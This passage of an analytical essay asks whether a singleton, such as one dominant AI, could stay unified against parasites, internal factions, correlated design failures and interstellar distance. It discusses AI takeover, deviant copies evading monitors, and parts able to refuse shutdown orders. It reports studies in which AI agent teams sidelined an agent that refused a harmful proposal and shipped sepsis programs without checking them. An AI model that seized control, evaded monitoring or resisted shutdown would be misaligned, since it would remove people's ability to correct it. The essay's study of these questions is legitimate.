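Tierra is strong evidence that one program can give rise to parasites, but much weaker evidence that it can give rise to independent rivals. The 45-instruction parasite depended on its hosts and became less successful when hosts were scarce. None of the programs could override the operating system that gave them memory and removed them. In this respect, the operating system was like a singleton that allowed its parts to evolve.

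### Shulman's superorganisms and Hanson's reply

Selection among copies can also favour self-sacrifice. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations, which are software that reproduces the behaviour of particular human brains. A superorganism is a group of related emulations willing to be deleted for the group's aims.

Such a group could be very productive. It could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful copies, and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to survive would resist both practices.

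Competition would then favour the superorganisms. If emulations are cheap to copy, their numbers grow until wages barely cover the rent of a computer, and even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid the rest. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but also kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

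Shulman argues that this would make a singleton easier to form and maintain. A government could test one saved mind thoroughly, then use copies of it to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with as many as one officer for each of the other residents. It could replace each officer before the officer's values drifted. Rival superorganisms could even merge by treaty, using joint teams of inspectors who monitored everyone and were regularly reset to their saved states.

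Robin Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are harder to achieve than they look. Species and human organizations achieve a lot of loyalty on small scales, such as a team or a firm, but much less across a nation. It may not be possible to copy an emulation's values separately from the rest of its mind. If different parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may also diverge, and finding every divergence could take a lot of resources.

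Hanson also thinks that constantly returning to one saved mind would slow innovation. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge, and a mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. For example, a new emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson concludes that superorganisms might be somewhat larger than today's organizations, but need not include a whole civilization.

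Hanson's objections are strongest against the claim that competition would produce a singleton. An established singleton could accept slower innovation, and it could use contracts between its parts as long as it could still enforce them. The effort needed to find divergent values is harder to avoid, because the removal rate $d$ depends on it. Shulman's argument is also weaker once a singleton exists, because competition between superorganisms would no longer discourage disloyalty. The singleton would have to rely entirely on testing, replacement and policing.

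### Tivy's case that unity is impossible

The most ambitious argument for internal collapse is Wolf Tivy's *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 1 December 2023). Tivy argues that no agent can remain unified after taking over the world, even if it began with good intentions and great intelligence.

Tivy first argues that an agent that succeeds in changing the world also changes the conditions in which its values made sense. Tivy's example is liberty, which had a fairly clear meaning in eighteenth-century America but has since become ambiguous, partly because of its own success. Political institutions face the same difficulty because they prepare for the kinds of threat their founders could imagine.

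The agent must also divide its work, and Tivy expects the divisions to become factions. Armies, industries and intelligence agencies develop their own politics even when they agree on ultimate values. Some disagreements can't be settled by thinking alone. To learn whether industrial machinery or self-replicating nanotechnology is the better basis for an economy, a singleton might have to build both on a large scale. Each side would then have territory, resources and plans that conflict with the other's. If the ruler left them alone, it would lose control, but if it tried to manage every detail, it would take on too much of the conflict to stay coherent.

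An outside enemy could force these factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none. Tivy therefore expects them to seek independence from one another and sometimes go to war, until the only values left are those that help them survive.

A singleton's values can change without it losing power. It splits only if its parts interpret those values differently and the centre cannot decide which interpretation to follow.

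The argument that divisions become factions relies heavily on examples from human institutions. Officials have careers, families and ambitions that their departments did not give them, and no government can copy or reset its officials. An AI subsystem would have similar interests of its own only if its designers gave it narrow goals or trained it to maximize its own results. Specialization alone need not create factions. Multicellular organisms can have more than 200 types of sterile cell, by Howe and colleagues' count, and these mostly cooperate. Even so, copies of an AI that share a goal may disagree about the facts, and a subsystem that has spent a century building one kind of economy may be a poor judge of another kind.

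A better argument that a singleton's parts would become rivals is that it would have no outside competitors. Competition between animals helped create the mechanisms that hold a body together. But those mechanisms keep working when there is no immediate threat, just as an animal's liver still functions when no predator is nearby. A singleton would have to maintain its defences deliberately over immense periods, which is difficult, but it does not follow that it would need an enemy every day.

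### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Tivy's last argument is mathematical. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their values and cooperate with their own copies. Tivy thinks they failed because of fundamental limits on self-reference.

These limits are real. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for all its own statements. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Martin Löb proved that if such a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$.

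Löb's theorem creates a problem for an AI that wants to build a successor. The AI might let the successor take any action that the successor proves is safe. To justify this in advance, the AI would like to prove that any statement its successor proves is true. But if both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem implies that the AI can prove this in general only if the system is inconsistent, in which case it can prove every statement.

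A successor may stay stable even if the singleton cannot prove that it will. Limits on what can be proved about all programs still leave many particular programs easy to check, such as one that only prints a word and stops. A singleton could keep the part that controls copying simple enough to verify, or check each of its successor's proofs separately. It would also need evidence about hardware and the outside world, where formal proof cannot give complete certainty.

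Löb's theorem can even help copies cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates with an exact copy of itself if it finds a proof that the copy will cooperate. Let $C$ be the statement that the program cooperates. Since both copies run the same code, a proof of $C$ would make each cooperate. The proof system they use can therefore prove "if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove $C$, so both copies find the proof and cooperate if they search long enough.

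This example is far simpler than keeping a civilization together, but it is a counterexample to Tivy's claim that any attempt to design such a system runs into the limits of self-reference. Tivy calls the theorems only suggestive. Palladium went further when it advertised the issue in *Silicon Nemesis*, calling the AI safety field's project "physically and mathematically impossible". Tivy has a good case that a singleton could not be certain of its own stability in advance. The case that it must fall apart is much weaker and depends mainly on the comparison with human institutions.

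### Teams of AI agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about divided work. It compares single AI agents with teams of agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. When one agent in a consulting team refused to help with a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it.

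*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., November 2026) investigated why this happens. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that could not communicate directly with one another.

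With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always make worse teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models.

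Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they found it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

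All the agents worked toward a common goal, and the failures did not come from agents pursuing power or resources of their own. Many agents stayed too strictly within their assigned tasks. They also did not reproduce, so the experiments could not test whether selection would favour a deviant lineage. The study used only Claude models and short tasks, so it provides only limited evidence about a mature singleton.

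It is still relevant because the same failure could protect a real deviant. Suppose a copy that manages a warehouse finds an unauthorized program on another department's computers and ignores it because computer security is not its job. If enough copies do this, the removal rate $d$ may fall below the deviants' copying rate, even though every copy that ignored them is loyal.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help in the experiments. The best remedy combined written safety requirements for the system with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. A singleton could appoint such leads throughout its territory, but each would need broad powers to correct other subsystems. A lead that deviated could use those powers to protect its own copies.

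## What uniformity costs

A singleton could avoid much of the trouble with its own parts by making them all alike. Selection cannot act on identical copies, and a monitor can recognize a deviant by comparing it with the standard. The usual objection is that a uniform system is brittle. It adapts slowly because it contains no alternatives, its parts all share the same faults, and a parasite that can exploit one copy can exploit them all. There is good evidence that uniformity causes each of these problems in living things, but a singleton could escape some of them in ways that organisms cannot.

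### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher stated the classic link between variety and adaptation in 1930. His fundamental theorem says that the rate at which natural selection raises a population's average fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. A simple version follows from the Price equation. Let the trait be fitness itself, $W$, measured as the number of copies a type leaves. If every copy has exactly the same fitness as its parent, the transmission term is zero and

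$$\Delta \bar{W} = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{W}{\bar{W}},\, W\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(W)}{\bar{W}}$$

Suppose half the copies in a population leave 1.1 copies each on average and the other half leave 0.9. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.01, so average fitness rises to 1.01 in the next generation. If every copy left exactly one, the variance would be zero and average fitness would not rise. Selection also uses up the variance, so once nearly every copy is of the better type, progress stops until a new variant appears.

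The theorem covers only the effect of selection. It leaves out changes in the environment, which can lower fitness as fast as selection raises it, as well as design. A singleton with a million identical copies could design an improvement and install it in all of them overnight. If this raised each copy's fitness from 1 to 1.1, average fitness would rise by 10% even though the variance was zero before and after. In the Price equation, the whole gain would appear in the transmission term.

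The singleton would still have to compare several designs before choosing one, but it could keep them as files in a test facility instead of putting copies to work. It would have to know what to test for, though. A varied population tries its alternatives under real conditions, including conditions no designer thought to simulate.

### Bet-hedging

Variety can also help a population that is not improving at all, if conditions change unpredictably. Suppose good and bad periods are equally likely, and two types multiply by different amounts in each:

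| | Good period | Bad period | Simple average | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Type B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Even mixture, rebalanced each period | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.175 | 1.17 |

Growth compounds, so the long-run rate is the geometric mean of the two numbers, which is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.77$ for type A. After 50 good and 50 bad periods, one unit of A shrinks to less than a hundred-billionth of a unit. One unit of B grows to about 47, and one unit of the mixture to about 5.7 million. Type A would die out on its own, but adding it to B makes the whole grow faster because A does well when B does badly, an effect biologists call bet-hedging.

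The mixture performs this well only if someone restores equal shares after every period. Without rebalancing, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 1.8 over each pair of good and bad periods, and exceeds 350 to 1 after ten pairs. Free competition would therefore destroy the mixture, but a singleton could preserve it by moving resources from one type to the other.

This kind of variety does not have to be heritable. Many desert plants produce seeds that don't all germinate in the same year, so a single drought cannot kill all the seeds, even if they have the same genes. A singleton could likewise keep both designs in its master files and make any number of copies of each.

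A singleton that always knew what kind of period was coming would do better than the even mixture. It could switch entirely to the right type and grow by a factor of 1.90 per period. Forecasts that were right more than about 68% of the time would also beat the mixture. But this assumes that the singleton knows how each type performs in each kind of period, and bet-hedging is most valuable when it doesn't know this.

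### The corn blight of 1970

In the 1940s, breeders discovered corn whose cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, kept it from producing pollen. With this corn, seed companies could make hybrid seed without removing the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* reports that almost all hybrid corn in the United States had this cytoplasm by 1970. A previously unknown race of fungus then appeared that was especially destructive to these plants. *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* reports that the epidemic of 1970–71 reduced the corn yield by 15% and caused losses of more than $1 billion, or over $6 billion in today's money.

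Breeders had put the same cytoplasm into many inbred lines, so the hybrids differed in their other genes but shared the one component that made them vulnerable. A singleton with a thousand specialist designs could have the same weakness if those designs all used the same operating system or the same method of checking updates.

The epidemic also destroyed far less than the whole crop, and seed companies could return to ordinary cytoplasm because they still had seed with it. Plant breeders have since tried to prevent another epidemic, and *Cytoplasm affects grain weight and filled-grain ratio in indica rice* describes their interest in using more kinds of cytoplasm in rice to make one less likely. A singleton could store retired designs as a fallback, but they would help only if it survived long enough to bring them back.

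### The Red Queen and the bdelloid rotifers

The fungus caused so much damage because its host was so common. In general, selection favours parasites that can infect the most common type of host, because they have the most victims, and this gives rare types of host an advantage. Hosts then have to keep changing just to stay as fit as they were. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. It is one explanation for sex, which mixes genes and so produces offspring that parasites have not yet adapted to.

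Levi Morran and colleagues tested this explanation in 2011 with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and a bacterium that kills it. Some worms could only fertilize themselves, which produces much less varied offspring than mating does. When the bacteria evolved alongside the worms, the self-fertilizing populations died out within 20 generations, while populations that had to mate survived. Worms that could reproduce either way came to mate much more often, and kept doing so only if the bacteria continued to evolve. In the wild, Mark Dybdahl and Curtis Lively found in the 1990s that parasites of a New Zealand snail infected clones that had recently been common more than rare ones.

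Bdelloid rotifers are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that uniform lineages always lose to their parasites. These microscopic freshwater animals seem to have lived without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years, and biologists have never confirmed a male. If the hypothesis were right, bdelloids should have disappeared long ago, but they have split into hundreds of species.

Part of the explanation may be that bdelloids can escape parasites by drying out completely and blowing away in the wind. In 2010, Christopher Wilson and Paul Sherman showed that drying could rid laboratory populations of a deadly fungus and that the dried animals could blow away and found healthy populations elsewhere. Bdelloids are also less uniform than the word "asexual" suggests. They mutate, they have acquired many genes from bacteria and fungi, and some genetic studies suggest that they occasionally exchange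 genes with one another.

The bdelloids show that a lineage can last a very long time without regular sex, but not that identical copies can. A singleton could escape parasites in a similar way, by shutting down infected machines, erasing them and restarting them from a clean file. Unlike the bdelloids, it could also fix the weakness in every copy before the restart. Parasites like those in Tierra could then spread only between infection and repair.

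### An arms race in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) examined what an arms race does to programs that a language model designs. The study used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. Because any warrior can overwrite another's instructions, small changes in code can have large effects. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified old ones, and a selection procedure kept the best.

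In the first experiment, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. At least one of the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the human programs, while a single evolved warrior could beat or tie 27.9% on average. The varied collection therefore covered far more threats than a typical member did, although the comparison favors the collection because each human program had a warrior evolved specifically to defeat it.

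In the second experiment, which was closer to an arms race, the model evolved a new warrior each round to defeat the previous ones. The researchers repeated this from 96 different starting programs, then tested the champions against 317 human programs that had played no part in their evolution. Later champions beat or tied more of these programs, and one beat or tied 84.5% of them. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, but their code stayed as varied as before.

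This gives some support to Millidge's expectation that a general design can replace many specialists. But the convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

When each new warrior had to face as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions fell by 77%. A singleton that remembered every past attack could similarly avoid reopening old weaknesses, which a population of hosts cannot do on purpose. But the earlier champions never changed, so the experiment did not include a parasite that kept adapting to the current design.

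Variety was still useful during the search. The selection procedure kept the best warrior from each of many behavioural types, and the results were significantly worse when the researchers made all warriors compete for a single place.

### Independently written programs

A natural reply to the argument from brittleness is that a singleton could maintain variety on purpose. Engineers have tried this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. Like the voting that protects stored bits, this method depends on the assumption that failures are independent.

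*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with each other. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

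Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle they form at one of the points. They lie on a line if that angle is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot about zero. Shared failures involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

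Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently replicated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) and got a similar result. They gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

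Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because a majority of their members made the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson concluded that deliberate variety may provide less protection than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They suggested looking for common causes of failure and changing the designs to remove them, as hardware engineers do. A singleton could do this more thoroughly than any company. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates required of critical systems.

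### Correlated errors among AI models

A singleton's designs would probably have more in common than the students' programs did, because the same mind would have written them all. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a backup is most useful.

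Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually about 0.1 to 0.3.

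The effect of such correlations on a group is easy to calculate. If $N$ estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unknown quantities. Thirty of their answers were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise the number above 1.7.

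A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but majority voting couldn't identify which one.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once, which is the kind of failure that would threaten a singleton. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

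Researchers disagree about how much of this similarity is real. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models' answers to open-ended requests were 71% to 82% similar on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will resemble each other anyway. They still found some similarity after allowing for this, but just prompting the models differently made their answers more varied.

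A similar objection applies to shared errors. Two unrelated students tend to both fail the hardest questions in an exam. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reports that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared after adjusting for the difficulty of each question, and some of it became slightly negative. But the paper also shows that this correction can hide real similarity. If all the models in a study have the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look difficult.

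A problem that none of a singleton's designs can solve is equally dangerous to its survival whether the designs share a flaw or the problem is hard for any mind. The cause does affect the remedy, because more variety can help only with flaws that some other design would lack.

One promising remedy is to mix designs of different ability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a leading model and an openly available one. A singleton could therefore use older or simpler designs to check its newest ones. However, weaker judges make more mistakes, and the group with the most independent errors did not always have the most accurate majority.

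### When useful variety becomes a rival

Whether variety endangers a singleton depends partly on whether the singleton can still take resources from each part. In the bet-hedging example, if the types start with equal shares, type B holds about 86% of all resources after one bad period. To restore the balance, the singleton must take about 42% of B's resources just when B is strongest. If B had its own goals and could refuse permanently, the type that the singleton kept as insurance would become its rival.

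Using several designs under one authority can protect a singleton against a fungus-like parasite or a faulty chip, but it offers less protection against a mistake by the authority itself. If the centre sends every site a disastrous order, variety will help only if some sites can disobey, and those sites could also disobey an order to shut down. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain an internal ecology of different societies in case it goes wrong, which raises the same problem. The societies may be unable to correct a bad singleton through advice alone, and if they are strong enough to resist it, they could also end it.

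Some arrangements fall between these extremes. A site might be able to delay an order for a month but not reject it, or several sites might have to approve any change to the master file. Parts with a veto could also lack the means to copy themselves or acquire resources. These powers would stop many hasty mistakes without creating a second government. They would not stop a mistaken order that the centre reissued after every delay, or a mistake that all the sites shared.

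A singleton without enemies would need less variety than a species does. The Red Queen applies to opponents that adapt, and earthquakes and ageing hardware don't evolve to exploit the most common design. The singleton also wouldn't have to grow as fast as possible. The mixture would outgrow a type whose numbers stayed constant in both good and bad periods, but without competitors that type could last as long as those conditions did. Large reserves and slow, well-tested changes could replace much of the variety that competition makes necessary.

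A single dominant AI would still face parasites that arose from its own software and events that its designs had never been exposed to. Stored alternative designs would help with both, but only if something noticed the failure and could switch to them. If the failure were in the AI's own judgment, the AI might not notice it, and a backup that could act without its permission would already have some of the independence of a rival.

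## How distance weakens a single authority

A distant colony has some independence whether or not the singleton wants it to, because orders and inspectors take time to arrive. Biologists have worked out how much contact two populations need to stay alike, and a singleton that spread to other stars would have a similar problem keeping its distant parts alike.

### Isolation and migration in living things

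A few founders rarely represent the whole population they leave, so a new population often differs from the old one from the start, which biologists call a founder effect. Suppose one in 1,000 of a singleton's copies has an unusual habit, and the singleton sends one randomly chosen copy to settle each of 100 billion stars. In about 100 million of the colonies, every later copy would descend from one with the habit.

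Local conditions can also make a rare variant common. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response* gives the example of a very old gene variant that is rare in marine sticklebacks but has repeatedly helped freshwater populations reduce their armour plates.

Populations without contact grow apart even if no variant has an advantage. If each of $N$ copies has a probability $u$ of a neutral mutation per generation, about $Nu$ of these mutations appear each generation, and each has a $1/N$ chance of eventually taking over by drift. A population therefore accumulates neutral changes at the rate $u$, whatever its size, and after $t$ generations two isolated populations differ by about $2ut$ changes. If $u$ is one in a million, they differ by about two changes after a million generations. With good error correction, $u$ could be so small that copying errors alone would effectively never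 separate two colonies.

Migration works against divergence. The standard model has an island where migrants from a continent replace a fraction $m$ of the population each generation. None of the migrants carries the local variant, which leaves $1+s$ times as many offspring as the continental type. While the variant is rare, selection multiplies its share by about $1+s$ per generation and migration multiplies it by $1-m$. It can spread if

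$$(1+s)(1-m) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad m < \frac{s}{1+s}$$

For small values, the right-hand side is almost equal to $s$, so the island loses a local variant if the migration rate exceeds the variant's advantage. This is the rule in Yeaman (2022), *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation*.

The equation for the island in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) also gives the share $p$ at which a surviving variant settles. For organisms with one copy of each gene, it is

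$$p = 1 - \frac{m(1+s)}{s}$$

With a 5% advantage, the variant settles at 79% of the population if migrants replace 1% of it each generation, settles at 16% if they replace 4%, and disappears if they replace 5%.

Small populations lose locally favoured variants more easily because chance can remove them despite selection. In simulations from *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, the favoured variant's expected frequency fell below 10% on the smallest islands when migration was only a quarter as strong as selection. On the largest islands, this happened only when migration and selection were almost equally strong.

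### Updates and inspections as migration

A singleton's updates could affect a colony as migration affects a local population. A local variant with a 5% advantage persists if the centre replaces 1% of the colony's copies with the approved version each generation, but dies out if it replaces 10%. Yeaman adds that when a trait depends on many variants with small effects, migration can overwhelm each of them even if selection on the whole trait is strong. Regular updates might therefore prevent a colony from changing through many small steps but fail to remove one large change.

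In some ways the singleton would have more power than migration does. Migrants replace residents of every type, but an inspector can look for a particular variant and delete only that. The singleton could also replace a whole colony at once. *Temporal variation may have diverse impacts on range limits* explains why total replacement matters. If migrants replace half of a population every generation, a variant can survive if it leaves more than twice as many offspring as the others. If they replace everybody in half of the generations and nobody in the rest, the average is the same, but the first total replacement removes the variant however large its advantage.

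The comparison fails most seriously when a colony controls its own receivers and can ignore updates, because the island model treats $m$ as fixed. A variant that blocks updates reduces $m$ to zero for every variant in the colony, so it could persist with hardly any advantage. The model also assumes that the continent never changes. If the centre's goals drifted, its updates would spread the drift to colonies that had kept the original goals.

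### From light-hours to light-years

Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so a question and its answer take about eight. On 18 November 2026, the Voyager 1 spacecraft became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. Four days earlier, NASA had noticed that it was no longer receiving usable data from the probe. A command and its reply together take two days, and NASA says that finding the cause could take weeks or longer.

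Millidge doubts that delays like these would prevent an AI from controlling the solar system. Empires in the age of sail held together although travel between their parts took months or even a year. A signal would take at most about a year to reach the edge of the Oort cloud, a shell of icy bodies around the Sun. Those empires also lost colonies, though, and an AI might experience the delay differently. If it thought 1,000 times as fast as a person, an eight-hour delay would be like 11 months. But unlike an empire, a singleton could send a copy of itself to govern Neptune.

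The delays are much longer outside the solar system. The table shows how much a deviant lineage that doubles every year could grow during one exchange of messages, if nobody nearby stopped it.

| Distance | Round trip at the speed of light | Growth during the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sun to Neptune | About 8 hours | 0.06% |
| Sun to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 8.4 years | About 340-fold |
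| Across the Galaxy | About 200,000 years | Until it runs out of material |

Despite the delay, the centre could send an update to Proxima Centauri every day, and one would arrive every day, 4.2 years out of date. If the colony installed them all, $m$ could be as high there as on Earth. But the delay would weaken the centre's ability to respond to events. It would learn of a revolt after 4.2 years, and if the rebels had stopped accepting updates, it would have to send a force. At a tenth of the speed of light, the force would arrive about 46 years after the revolt began. If the revolt were on the other side of the Galaxy, the force would arrive 1.1 million years after it began.

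A singleton would therefore have to leave most decisions to local monitors that could act within seconds. This would work well against a single deviant program, but not against a change that also affected the monitors. The centre would be too far away to respond to such a change in time.

### Regions that lose contact permanently

Under the most widely accepted model of the universe, the expansion of space will continue to accelerate. If so, light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, as Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond this limit, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

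A probe can make a round trip only to half the distance it could reach one way. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so about seven-eighths of the galaxies that a singleton could still reach are too far away for a probe to return or even report back. An expedition to one of them would eventually be beyond the singleton's control, whatever its goals.

Nearer galaxies will lose contact later. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, light leaving our Local Group, 55 galaxies held together by gravity, will no longer be able to reach the nearest neighbouring group. Other groups will become isolated at about the same time. Until then, neighbouring groups could exchange messages hundreds of times.

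Bostrom's rule that singletons out of causal contact can coexist fits this distant future. One singleton could turn into millions, each supreme in its own group of galaxies. The rule is harder to apply before then, because a colony in the middle may be able to affect two others that can never affect each other. If the middle colony can resist both neighbours, neither neighbour is a singleton, even though they are out of contact with each other.

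Recent measurements have made permanent isolation less certain. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy, which accelerates the universe's expansion, is decaying. In one model they fitted, the universe may eventually collapse. *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025) finds that the expansion could already be slowing. If the acceleration ends permanently, regions that now seem certain to lose contact might remain in reach of each other, and a singleton could not rely on distance to keep its former colonies away.

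### Hanson's race to the frontier

Distance also creates opportunities for selection, because the first colonists to arrive somewhere can take whatever they find. Robin Hanson modelled this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star with useful planets, build up resources for a time $s$, and launch seeds toward other oases. If the seeds travel a distance $x$ at speed $v$, the time between one landing and the next is

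$$T = s + \frac{x}{v}$$

plus any time needed to stop. A colony that stays longer can launch more seeds, but its descendants advance more slowly. If it launches $N$ seeds and one in $A$ survives the journey, it founds $G = N/A$ new colonies on average. At the very edge of the settled region, where every oasis is still free, selection favours the strategy that makes the overall speed $x/T$ as high as possible while keeping $G$ at 1 or more.

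To see why, suppose each colony at the edge founded two new ones. Some of their descendants could leave earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. This would continue until each colony at the edge founded only one successor and all its other seeds were lost on the way.

For example, two types of colonist might both travel ten light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so that each trip takes 20 years. The patient type stays at each star for 30 years and founds ten new colonies. The hasty type stays for 20 years and founds only one. The patient type advances ten light-years every 50 years and the hasty type every 40, so after 10,000 years the hasty type is 500 light-years ahead. It reaches the stars there first, even though the patient type has far more descendants per colony.

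Hanson expects colonists who fall behind to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations. The result would resemble a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Wei Dai objected in 1998 that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. In his email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but acknowledged that somebody would have to work out a model.

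The conclusion holds only if colonists differ in their values or their values can change, colonies are free to act on those values, and the expansion lasts long enough for selection to have an effect. Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases. Enforcement would be especially difficult against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He lists coordination between colonies among the important issues that the model leaves out.

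An established singleton would initially violate most of these assumptions. Hanson (2003) accepted in an online discussion that unified control over the universe could override evolution in the long run, though he thought nothing less would. Hanson (2008) similarly argued that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The model therefore describes well what might happen after a singleton lost control, but it does not show that a singleton would lose control.

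### Probes that start with the same goals

If every probe starts with the same verified goals, selection has no differences in goals to act on. The probes also have no reason to race each other, provided the goal is shared. They could divide up the stars before leaving and spend a century at each if that served the goal.

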